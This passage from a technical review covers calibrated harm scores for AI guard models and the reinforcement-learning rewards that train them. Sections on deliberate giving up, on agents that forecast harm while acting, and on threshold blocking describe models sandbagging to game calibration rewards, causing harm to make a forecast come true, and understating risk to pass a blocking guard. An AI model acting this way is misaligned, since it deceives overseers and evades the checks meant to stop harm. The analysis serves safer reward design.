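In *DreamGuard*, the word "calibrated" refers to the thresholds. *DreamGuard* records the highest score in each of a set of safe runs and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of such runs would trigger it. As with the phishing test described earlier, this limits false alarms without making the score a probability. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark used for training, only one of 27 safe runs seems to have raised a false alarm, since all the published false-alarm rates for that benchmark are multiples of 1/27. The 95% interval for that rate extends to about 19%. With the same thresholds,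 false-alarm rates on three other benchmarks ranged from 9.8% to 29.4%.

### Learning from safety labels instead

Most guards learn from labels on texts, with no record of what happened afterward. LLaDA-Guard, the model in *Safety Reconstructed*, is an unusually careful version of this approach. It estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe, and how likely if it were safe, by hiding some of its words and measuring how well the model can restore them under each assumption. The difference is a log-odds score:

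$$s = \ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

Converting $s$ to a probability in the usual way assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so this guard needs the same base-rate correction as one trained on balanced data.

Ranking and calibration are only weakly connected in the published comparison. AUPRC is another measure of ranking, based on the share of the guard's alarms that are correct and the share of unsafe texts it catches. ECE here is calculated from the guard's confidence in its verdicts.

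| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.113 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 |

Llama Guard 3 shows the opposite pattern to Qwen3Guard. It ranks texts worst of the four but is the second best calibrated. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 3% on one set of model responses and 27% on an OpenAI moderation dataset. LLaDA-Guard's ECE on the OpenAI dataset was still 16%.

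Training on labels may encourage overconfidence because the text almost determines the label. A guard that has learned the labelling rules can keep lowering its training loss by moving its scores toward 0 and 1. Runs that look alike at a decision point can end differently, so training on outcomes penalizes extreme scores. This can't be the whole explanation, since LLaDA-Guard learned from labels too. When the researchers had the same model predict the verdict directly, its ranking and verdicts got worse, but they did not report the effect on calibration.

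*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cuts simulated agent runs at key decision points, much as in the recipe above, but its labels are a model's judgments instead of known outcomes. The cuts produced 75,180 training examples, and GPT-5.5 labelled each partial run as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. The guard model learns to predict how the run will continue before it gives a verdict, which could help it detect delayed harm, but the verdict is a category rather than a probability.

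The examples also couldn't show how often unsafe runs occur in practice, because Xiong and colleagues kept only runs that matched the kind of risk they wanted to create. Of the resulting examples, 55% are unsafe or potentially unsafe.

### Missing and misleading outcomes

Even a complete log of real runs lacks outcomes for blocked actions. If a guard blocks every action scored above 9%, its logs can't be used to check whether actions scored 20% end in harm 20% of the time. Labeling all blocked actions as harmful would teach the next model to repeat the old guard's decisions, and leaving them out can be worse.

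Suppose 100 deletions look the same in the logs, and 10 of them would destroy needed data. A reviewer who checks the backups stops 8 of those 10 and 12 harmless ones. Of the 80 deletions that run, only 2 lose data, so the model learns a risk of 2.5%. If the developer then removes the reviewer because the scores are low, the loss rate rises to 10%. The 2.5% was accurate only for deletions that a reviewer had approved.

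A developer can find out what some blocked actions would have done by running them on a copy of the system. If the developer picks 5% of the blocked actions at random, giving each a weight of 20 in training restores the right proportions on average. The weights make the estimates noisier, and the copy has to resemble the real system closely enough to produce the same outcomes.

That condition is hard to meet in a simulation. In *JANUS*, no real tools run, and a language model writes the result of every call. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the simulator would have to include an access token with excessive permissions and backups on the same volume as the data. If the scenario's designer left these details out, the simulated deletion would probably end harmlessly, and the model would learn from that outcome. Simulations can also overstate harm if they lack the permission checks and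 recovery tools that limit damage in practice.

A harm score learned from one agent's runs also depends on that agent's habits. In the same state, a model that usually asks before deleting a table has a lower risk than one that doesn't. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that such differences can be large. On replies to the PKU prompts, the streaming Qwen3Guard had a Brier score of 0.010 when Gemma 2 wrote the replies and 0.192 when Llama 3 did, probably because Gemma's replies were unsafe much less often. Updating the agent can therefore make its harm scores wrong even if the tools, tasks and scorer stay the same, so a predictor needs to be tested again when it is used with a new agent.

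## Reinforcement-learning experiments that reward accurate probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each task, a program rewards each attempt, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. An attempt can include reasoning and a written probability, so a developer can reward the model for giving an accurate probability. Most experiments of this kind reward accurate confidence in the model's own success, and some reward accurate forecasts of real events. Harm probabilities raise an extra problem because the agent that gives the probability may also choose the action.

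### What a reward for correctness leaves out

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states its confidence, it gets the same reward whether it writes 5% or 95%, so the reward doesn't encourage accurate probabilities. The model also loses nothing by guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0.

This reward makes token probabilities less accurate. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that gives each of several fixed options a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If option A is correct 60% of the time and option B 40%, the model gets the highest average reward by always picking A. The reward therefore pushes every probability to 0 or 1, as the linear reward derived earlier does.

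*SanSi* corrects this by subtracting from the reward the probability that the model gave to the option it picked. A correct choice given 90% now earns 0.1, and a wrong one loses 0.9. On average, the training signal follows the Brier score. In each of three training runs, this reward gave a lower ECE than ordinary supervised training, with ranges of 0.064 to 0.093 and 0.079 to 0.100 respectively. Accuracy was slightly lower in two of the three runs.

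### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did something similar for written confidence. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

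A correct answer given 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one given 90% loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the best report is the true probability. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

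Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With a log penalty in place of the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest report is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. The model would therefore do better to give up on a question that it could answer correctly half the time.

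Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, each with ten paragraphs of text. They removed the relevant paragraphs from many questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The last column of the table gives the average ECE on six other sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE elsewhere |
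|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, written confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The main result is the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, but the rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned something about individual questions. A model that always wrote 62% would also have an ECE near zero, and its Brier score would be about 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21.

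Token probabilities from the model trained only for correctness ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did, but they were poorly calibrated. Platt scaling might have largely fixed this, but the main comparison does not include that baseline. RLCR has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities. However, RLCR's ECE on those questions was still high, at 0.21.

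The improvement came mostly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before writing a number, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

Other researchers got weaker results with RLCR. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, used it to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested the model on six sets of problems, some from difficult competitions. RLCR gave an ECE of 0.22 and an accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 0.40 and 56.9% for the correctness reward. On a version of Llama, RLCR lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 52.1%.

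Lee and Lee tested a competing reward, under which the model also states its confidence in its reasoning, with penalties that tie this number to its confidence in the answer. Because of these penalties, the report that earns the highest expected reward can differ from the true probability. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the model should report 40% for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct. The method still had a lower ECE than RLCR in their tests, probably because the models were so overconfident that anything that lowered their stated confidence improved calibration.

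### Confidence after searching and after running code

RLCR was designed for models that answer questions without tools. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, starting with a pilot on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They compared the model without tools, the same model with a tool it could call when prompted, and a version trained to use the tool through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows each version's average confidence on questions that all three answered wrongly.

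| Test | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (factual questions) | Web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Agents were more confident in their wrong answers when they used search, and less confident when they used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

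This explanation is plausible, but the pilot can't separate it from two others. Search was tested only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject may matter as much as the tool. The trained versions also differ from the others in both tool and training, so training may contribute too. On NQ, prompting alone accounts for only 0.022 of the 0.069 increase, though on AIME 2024 it accounts for about half of the fall. Every version was badly overconfident, including those with a code interpreter.

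If the explanation is right, it is a problem for harm scores. A deletion can run without an error even if someone needed the data, so the feedback an agent usually gets about harm is more like the results of a search than the error from a failed program.

### Calibration rewards for agents that use tools

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with rewards for calibration, an approach they call Calibration Agentic RL. The agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018 on a local search engine and learned from NQ and HotpotQA questions. Two of the rewards subtract a Brier penalty with a weight $\lambda$:

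$$R = y - \lambda(q-y)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is RLCR. The researchers also designed a "margin-separated" reward, which guarantees that any correct answer earns at least 1 and any wrong one at most 0. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model on NQ and on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions that it did not train on:

| Reward | NQ accuracy | NQ ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE |
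|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Correctness only, temperature 1.5 | 43.1% | 0.500 | 34.8% | 0.583 |
| Brier penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Brier penalty, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

The margin-separated reward cut expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 68%, from 0.610 to 0.192, without lowering accuracy. RLCR cut ECE much further but halved accuracy on NQ.

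The published figures suggest that the RLCR agent gave only 0% or 100% as its confidence. On NQ, such an agent would be right with 100% confidence on 22% of questions, wrong with 100% confidence on 9%, and wrong with 0% confidence on the remaining 69%. Its ECE would be 0.091 and its AUROC 0.941, as reported.

This is consistent with the proof that RLCR rewards the best answer, because the proof assumes that the model states its true probability of being right, $p$. For any other stated confidence $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - q^2$. An agent that always writes 100% therefore loses reward on average whenever $p$ is below one half. If it switches to writing 0%, it earns zero whether its answer is right or wrong, so the reward no longer encourages it to answer well. An overconfident agent can easily settle on 0% before it learns to write an intermediate probability such as 30%.

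The margin-separated reward prevents this, but it creates a different problem. It pays $1 + \beta_1[1-(1-q)^2]$ for a correct answer and $-\beta_2 q^2$ for a wrong one. The part of the expected reward that depends on $q$ is

$$-\left[\,\beta_1\,p\,(1-q)^2 + \beta_2\,(1-p)\,q^2\,\right]$$

which is highest where $\beta_1 p(1-q) = \beta_2(1-p)q$. Solving for $q$ gives the best report:

$$q^* = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)}$$

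The best report equals $p$ only when $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. Otherwise the reward distorts the confidence just as unequal weights on errors do. For example, if $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, the best report for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct is 43%.

With equal weights, both called $\beta$, the margin-separated reward turns out to be the weighted Brier reward in another form:

$$R = (1+\beta)\left[\,y - \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,(q-y)^2\right]$$

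At $\beta = 1/2$ it is 1.5 times the reward with $\lambda = 1/3$. Xuan and colleagues do not report the weights they used, so their reward's small advantage over the reward with $\lambda = 1/3$ could come from a different penalty weight, from unequal weights that correct for overconfidence, or from chance.

The comparison with recalibration is also weak, because the researchers fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it. Even a fitted temperature could not have lowered some of these scores far enough, but an intercept could have. On NQ, the 3-billion-parameter agent trained with the margin-separated reward has a Brier score of 0.303. A constant forecast equal to that agent's accuracy would have a better score, 0.248, which shows how much improvement was possible. The constant forecast also beats all three models on both training datasets. On SimpleQA-verified, all three models beat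 the constant forecast, so reinforcement learning improved their forecasts in a way that an intercept alone could not.

The researchers also tested whether the calibration depended on the local search engine. They connected the agents to a live web search service, whose results are less predictable, and asked the SimpleQA-verified questions again. The agents trained with the margin-separated reward were better calibrated than those trained for correctness, and about as accurate. This is encouraging, but the test changed little besides the source of the evidence, because the agents were still searching for short factual answers.

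In a separate experiment, the researchers used the same reward to train an agent that uses a code interpreter. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH-500 was 0.057, compared with 0.151 for an agent trained only for correctness. On the much harder AIME 2024, its ECE was still 0.573, compared with 0.692 for the agent trained only for correctness.

### When models give up on purpose

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested directly whether models learn to answer wrongly in order to be well calibrated. They consider any pair of rewards, $f(c)$ for a correct answer with confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. They prove that giving up never pays, and that the true probability is a best report, exactly when

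$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

for every $c$, and a correct answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets these conditions. Doubling its Brier penalty breaks them, because the expected reward for an honest report becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative below 50%.

The table shows the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed. Questions are harder when more of the relevant paragraphs are missing.

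| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the reward favoured giving up below some probability of a correct answer, the model gave up mostly on hard questions, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. With no reward for correctness, it stopped answering correctly. Doubling the Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

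RLCR kept its accuracy here, but Xuan and colleagues saw its accuracy collapse with the same base model. Xuan and colleagues' agents had to search over several steps, and the studies also used different versions of the training algorithm, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. A reward that passes the test of Tan and colleagues removes the incentive to give up but doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

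### Rewarding the forecast alone

Developers can avoid encouraging deliberate mistakes by having the model settle on an answer before they reward its confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions, then asked in a separate step for its confidence $q$ that the answer was correct, and rewarded only that step. The reward was $\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, with limits to prevent infinite penalties. This log score would encourage deliberate mistakes if it also influenced the answers, but since the answer is already set, the model can earn more only by judging it better.

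On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but also a lower AUROC (0.817). The gains carried over unevenly to other questions. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but on CommonsenseQA it rose slightly from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC improved.

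Forecasting real events has the same advantage, because the forecaster can't influence the outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,120 questions about events such as elections and company decisions. The model received only news from before a cut-off date. A separate language model used later news to determine what had happened, and the reward was the log score of the forecast.

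The researchers then tested the model on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered the model's Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and its ECE by about half, from 0.218 to 0.104. The untrained model was a weak baseline, barely better than always answering 50%, but the trained model also beat an untrained one with about seven times as many parameters, which had a Brier score of 0.211. Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose platform generates such training data. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses a similar method for agents that search the web before forecasting. It bases the reward on the Brier score and gives replies without a valid probability the lowest possible reward, −1.

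If a guard gives its score as a token probability and the outcomes are known, a developer can train it directly on log loss, without reinforcement learning. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrow Decision Models* that direct training has the same optimum as a reward based on a proper scoring rule, but avoids the noise from sampling attempts. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model reasons before it writes a number, because the developer can then reward the reasoning that led to accurate forecasts.

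It can also train a reasoning guard that writes only verdicts. Such a guard has an implicit harm score, which is the share of repeated runs that end in "unsafe". *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) gives a way to reward an implicit probability of this kind. One runs the guard $M$ times on the same action and counts the $m$ verdicts that match the outcome. For two possible verdicts, the reward is

$$\hat R = \frac{2m}{M} - \frac{m(m-1) + (M-m)(M-m-1)}{M(M-1)}$$

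The first term rewards verdicts that match the outcome. The second penalizes agreement between runs, measured as the share of pairs of runs that give the same verdict. On average, the reward equals 1 minus twice the Brier penalty, so the guard earns the most reward when its share of "unsafe" verdicts matches how often harm follows.

### Rewards for rare harms

The Brier score works well as a reward for predicting success and election results, which are common enough, but it gives a weak training signal for rare harms. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a proper scoring rule by averaging the reward for a decision over many possible risk thresholds, and this construction also shows why the Brier score's signal is weak for rare harms.

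Suppose a system blocks actions with scores above a threshold $t$. Let a missed harm cost $1-t$ and a needless block cost $t$, which are the relative costs that make $t$ the right threshold. With a score of $q$, the system allows the action at every threshold above $q$ and blocks it at every threshold below. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average costs are

$$\int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} \;\;\text{if harmful}, \qquad \int_0^q t\,dt = \frac{q^2}{2} \;\;\text{if harmless}$$

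This is half the Brier score. A Brier reward therefore gives thresholds from 0 to 1% only a hundredth of the total weight, although a developer who fears irreversible damage would set the threshold in that range. Weighting each threshold $t$ by $1/[t(1-t)]$ produces log loss instead, which is why log loss is much better at distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

Log loss also suits a developer who worries more about underestimates than overestimates. If an action's true risk is 5%, an estimate of 1% increases expected log loss about 3.6 times as much as an estimate of 9%, while the Brier score penalizes both errors equally. Unlike a caution weight, log loss still makes 5% the best estimate to report. Tan and colleagues designed a range of proper rewards with different asymmetries, and models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily tended to be less overconfident.

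The scale a model uses also limits how small a probability it can give. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had their model write whole numbers from 0 to 10, so its smallest non-zero probability was 10%. Turtel and colleagues limited theirs to between 0.1% and 99.9%. That minimum would be low enough for many harms but not for the rarest.

A common step in the training algorithm can also undo a proper reward. Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. The original version then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose a model makes several forecasts for one recorded action, all close to $q$. If harm followed, the reward pushes the forecast up with a strength of $2(1-q)$, and if not, it pushes it down with a strength of $2q$. These pushes balance on average when $q$ equals the true risk $p$.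 But dividing by the spread makes them equally strong, so the average push is proportional to

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

which drives every forecast with a true risk below 50% toward zero. Bereket and Leskovec reported in 2025 that GRPO made models overconfident about uncertain outcomes. Turtel and colleagues and Tan and colleagues leave out the division. Anyone who trains harm scores should do the same, since otherwise nearly every action would end up with a score of zero.

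### When the agent that forecasts harm also acts

A limited search found no study that directly rewards an agent or a guard model for calibrated harm scores. The closest is *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026), which uses a Brier reward to train a model to estimate whether a business risk will materialize within a set period. The model has no influence on whether the risk materializes. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a guard model, but it rewards the model's label and explanation, not a probability.

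The Brier score creates different incentives when an agent forecasts harm instead of success. If an agent chooses an action with a risk $h$ and reports that risk honestly, its expected Brier reward is $-h(1-h)$, which is zero both for an action that is certain to be safe and for one that is certain to cause harm. The table deletion with a 2% risk receives −0.0196, so an agent rewarded only for its forecasts would get a higher reward by choosing a deletion that is certain to destroy customer records and reporting a risk of 100%. The models that gave deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence increased their forecast reward in the same way, by making the outcome certain.

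RLCR closes the loophole for answers by paying for correctness. Since completing a task doesn't rule out harm, harm needs its own penalty. If each harm costs $C$, the expected reward is

$$-Ch - h(1-h)$$

| Risk of the action | No penalty | $C = 0.2$ | $C = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | −0.020 | −0.024 | −0.040 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.35 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.20 | −1 |

With a penalty $C$ of 0.2, an action that is certain to cause harm still gets a higher reward than one with a 50% risk of harm. In general, it gets a higher reward than any action with a risk between $C$ and 1. The reward falls steadily as the risk rises only when $C$ is at least 1, the weight of the Brier term.

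A penalty of that size also stops an agent from making its forecast come true. Suppose an agent estimates early in a run that there is a 90% chance the run will cause harm. Its Brier penalty is 0.01 if harm follows and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the agent gains 0.8 by letting the harm happen. A harm penalty of 1 or more outweighs this gain.

Even then, the forecast reward affects which actions the agent chooses. With $C = 1$, a 2% risk of harm lowers the agent's expected reward by twice as much as the harm penalty alone would, because uncertain outcomes are harder to forecast. This is partly useful, since the agent earns more reward if it looks up where the backups are before it estimates the risk of the deletion. But it also makes the agent avoid actions just because their outcomes are uncertain, so the harm penalty should be much larger than the weight on the forecast reward.

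Developers can instead separate the forecast from the choice, as *Rewarding Doubt* does. The agent chooses an action under a reward for the task and a penalty for harm. It then estimates the probability that this fixed action will cause harm, and the reward for accuracy affects only the training of the words that state the probability. If the estimate covers the rest of the run, the developer must also prevent that reward from affecting the training of the agent's later actions. The same weights still produce both the actions and the estimates, so training one could accidentally change the other, although accuracy on trivia questions barely changed in *Rewarding Doubt*.

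Separation does not help if the score determines whether the agent may continue. Suppose a system blocks actions scored above 1/11, or about 9.1%, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing its task. If an action's true risk is 12%, reporting 9% instead raises the expected Brier penalty by only $0.03^2$, or 0.0009, and lets the agent earn the task reward. The Brier term would need a weight of more than 1,000 for reporting 12% to give the agent a higher expected reward.

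Setting the harm penalty to 10, the ratio used to derive that threshold, would remove this incentive. The average penalty for running the action would then be 1.2, more than the task is worth. But this works only if training detects the harms that occur. Where harms are likely to go unnoticed, the score should come from a separate model whose reward does not depend on whether the task is completed.

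## Tests on unfamiliar tools, formats and environments

Developers fit a harm score to one set of runs, then use it on later runs after adding tools, changing log formats or replacing the model behind the agent. Any difference between the two sets of runs is a distribution shift. Depending on what has changed, the old scores may still be accurate, a formula may correct them, or their errors may be detectable only from new outcomes.

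### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, only the inputs change. For example, after a developer fits a harm score to an agent that maintains databases, the agent might move to a team where it deletes tables far more often, but each deletion is as risky as before. In label shift, the base rate of harm changes, but harmful actions look the same as before, and so do harmless ones.

The most dangerous change is conditional shift, a change in the link between an action and its result. For example, the old storage system may have kept deleted tables for 30 days, while the new one erases them at once. Deletion is now irreversible, but the command and everything else the scorer reads are the same as before.

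Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can make accurate scores wrong. Suppose reading a table causes harm 0.1% of the time and deleting one causes harm 5% of the time, and the agent's scores match these rates. If deletions rise from a tenth of all actions to half, the overall rate of harm goes from about 0.6% to 2.6%, but both scores are still correct. A developer who noticed only the higher overall rate and corrected for it would raise the score for a deletion from 5% to about 19%.

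### Correcting for a new base rate

That correction, described earlier as a change to the log-odds, is right only when the shift is a pure label shift. Bayes' theorem shows why. The odds that an action with features $x$ is harmful are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{harm}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{no harm}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\Pr(x\mid \text{harm})}{\Pr(x\mid \text{no harm})}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. The last factor measures how much more typical $x$ is of harmful actions than of harmless ones. In a label shift it stays the same, so the developer only has to replace the base rate.

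Guards often learn from data in which half the cases are harmful. The base-rate odds of harm are then 1, so a score of 0.9, or odds of 9, means that the evidence multiplies the odds of harm by 9. Where only 2% of actions are harmful, the base-rate odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. The same evidence then gives odds of 9/49, a probability of about 0.16. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.02, and only scores above 0.98 stay above 0.5.

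The weak point is the assumption that harmless cases look the same in test sets and in real use. Test sets often include harmless cases written to resemble dangerous ones, whereas harmless actions in real use are mostly routine reads. If alarming-looking cases are ten times rarer among harmless actions in real use than in the test set, the last factor rises from 9 to 90, and the right score rises from 0.16 to about 0.65.

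### What reweighting can repair

A change in inputs can also spoil a recalibration curve, because the curve treats all actions with the same score alike. The developer can refit the curve after giving each old case a weight $w(x)$, which is how much more common such cases have become. If deletions make up five times as large a share of actions as before, each old deletion counts five times. Afrin and Shihab prove that with exact weights, the average loss $\ell$ of any curve $g$ on the new cases equals its weighted average on the old ones:

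$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\ell(g(S),Y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[w(x)\,\ell(g(S),Y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the score and $Y$ is the outcome. The equation holds only if each kind of input carries the same risk as before and every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the old data. Reweighting therefore cannot correct for a tool that never appears in the old logs.

If the same action leads to harm more or less often than before, reweighting cannot correct the scores, and no other method is guaranteed to do so without new outcome data. To see why, suppose a scorer gets identical inputs from two systems, but harm follows 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. It gives the same score in both, so the score is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

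Afrin and Shihab also simulated each kind of shift, using scores from 12 language models that judged whether answers were correct. The table shows the average Brier score after the shift. For the base-rate shift, the estimated correction used no labels. It estimated the new base rate by repeatedly correcting the new scores and taking their average as the next estimate.

| Simulated shift | Platt scaling alone | With estimated correction | With exact correction |
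|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, strong | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Inputs, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Base rate | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Link between score and outcome | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In a new environment, the same input may carry a different probability of harm. A developer can sometimes turn this into a change in how common each input is by giving the scorer the missing fact. For example, if the input states how long the storage system keeps deleted tables, and the training runs include both lenient and strict systems, a move to a strict system only makes one familiar kind of input more common.

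### Moving a correction to another kind of task

In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, thirteen language models judged other models' answers to real tasks and wrote the probability that each answer was correct. The results therefore concern correctness, not harm. The eight kinds of task included school mathematics, reading comprehension, summaries and code. The researchers fitted corrections to the probabilities on one kind of task and tested them on another, in 1,176 such transfers.

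The table covers the 448 main transfers, which used eight small open models as judges. The last column gives the share of transfers in which the correction worsened the Brier score.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | ECE | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.393 | |
| Temperature scaling, old task | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, old task | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, old task, reweighted | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
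| Platt scaling, old task, with estimated base rate | +0.023 | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from new task | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from new task | −0.136 | 0.257 | 12% |

Recalibrating with sixteen labels from the new task worked better than any correction fitted elsewhere. Reweighting had no effect because the old and new questions overlapped so little that a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. Estimating the base rate without labels made the results worse on average, although it had helped in the simulation where only the base rate changed.

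Temperature scaling helped here, but that is not a reason to use it for rare harms. The best method lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, hardly better than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would get. These judges were overconfident and ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61, so moving their scores toward 50% was bound to help. Where only 0.5% of actions are harmful, the same correction would make nearly every score far too high.

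For stronger judges, a correction fitted on another task was worse on average than no correction. Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on the old task raised the average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels lowered it to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232 without correction, 0.284 with the old correction and 0.180 with the new one. Each kind of task had only 40 answers, so results for single transfers are noisy.

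The difference in accuracy between two tasks was only weakly related to how well Platt scaling carried over between them. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that includes zero, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. The judge's own Brier score on the 16 labelled answers was a more reliable warning of such failures.

Corrections can fail even between similar tasks. The label-free recalibration by Zollo and colleagues, described earlier, lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.102 to 0.045 when they fitted and tested it within the same set of mathematics problems. When they fitted it on one set and tested it on the other, it raised the ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. Corrections did help when transferred between languages or between sets of factual questions. In all three tests, a score learned from the model's internal activations had a lower ECE than the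 recalibrated token probabilities.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) also reports good calibration on new question sets, in this case after reinforcement learning. But a new tool may change the consequences of an action, while new questions and the switch to live web search described earlier do not.

### Familiar dangers in unfamiliar formats

A familiar danger may also appear in a format that is new to the guard. For example, an attempt to leak customer data can appear as a chat message, a tool call deep in an agent's log or an exchange between two agents. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard, UniGuard, to handle all of these formats. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, agent runs and runs with several agents. With the original prompts and responses included, the training set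 had 8,482 examples.

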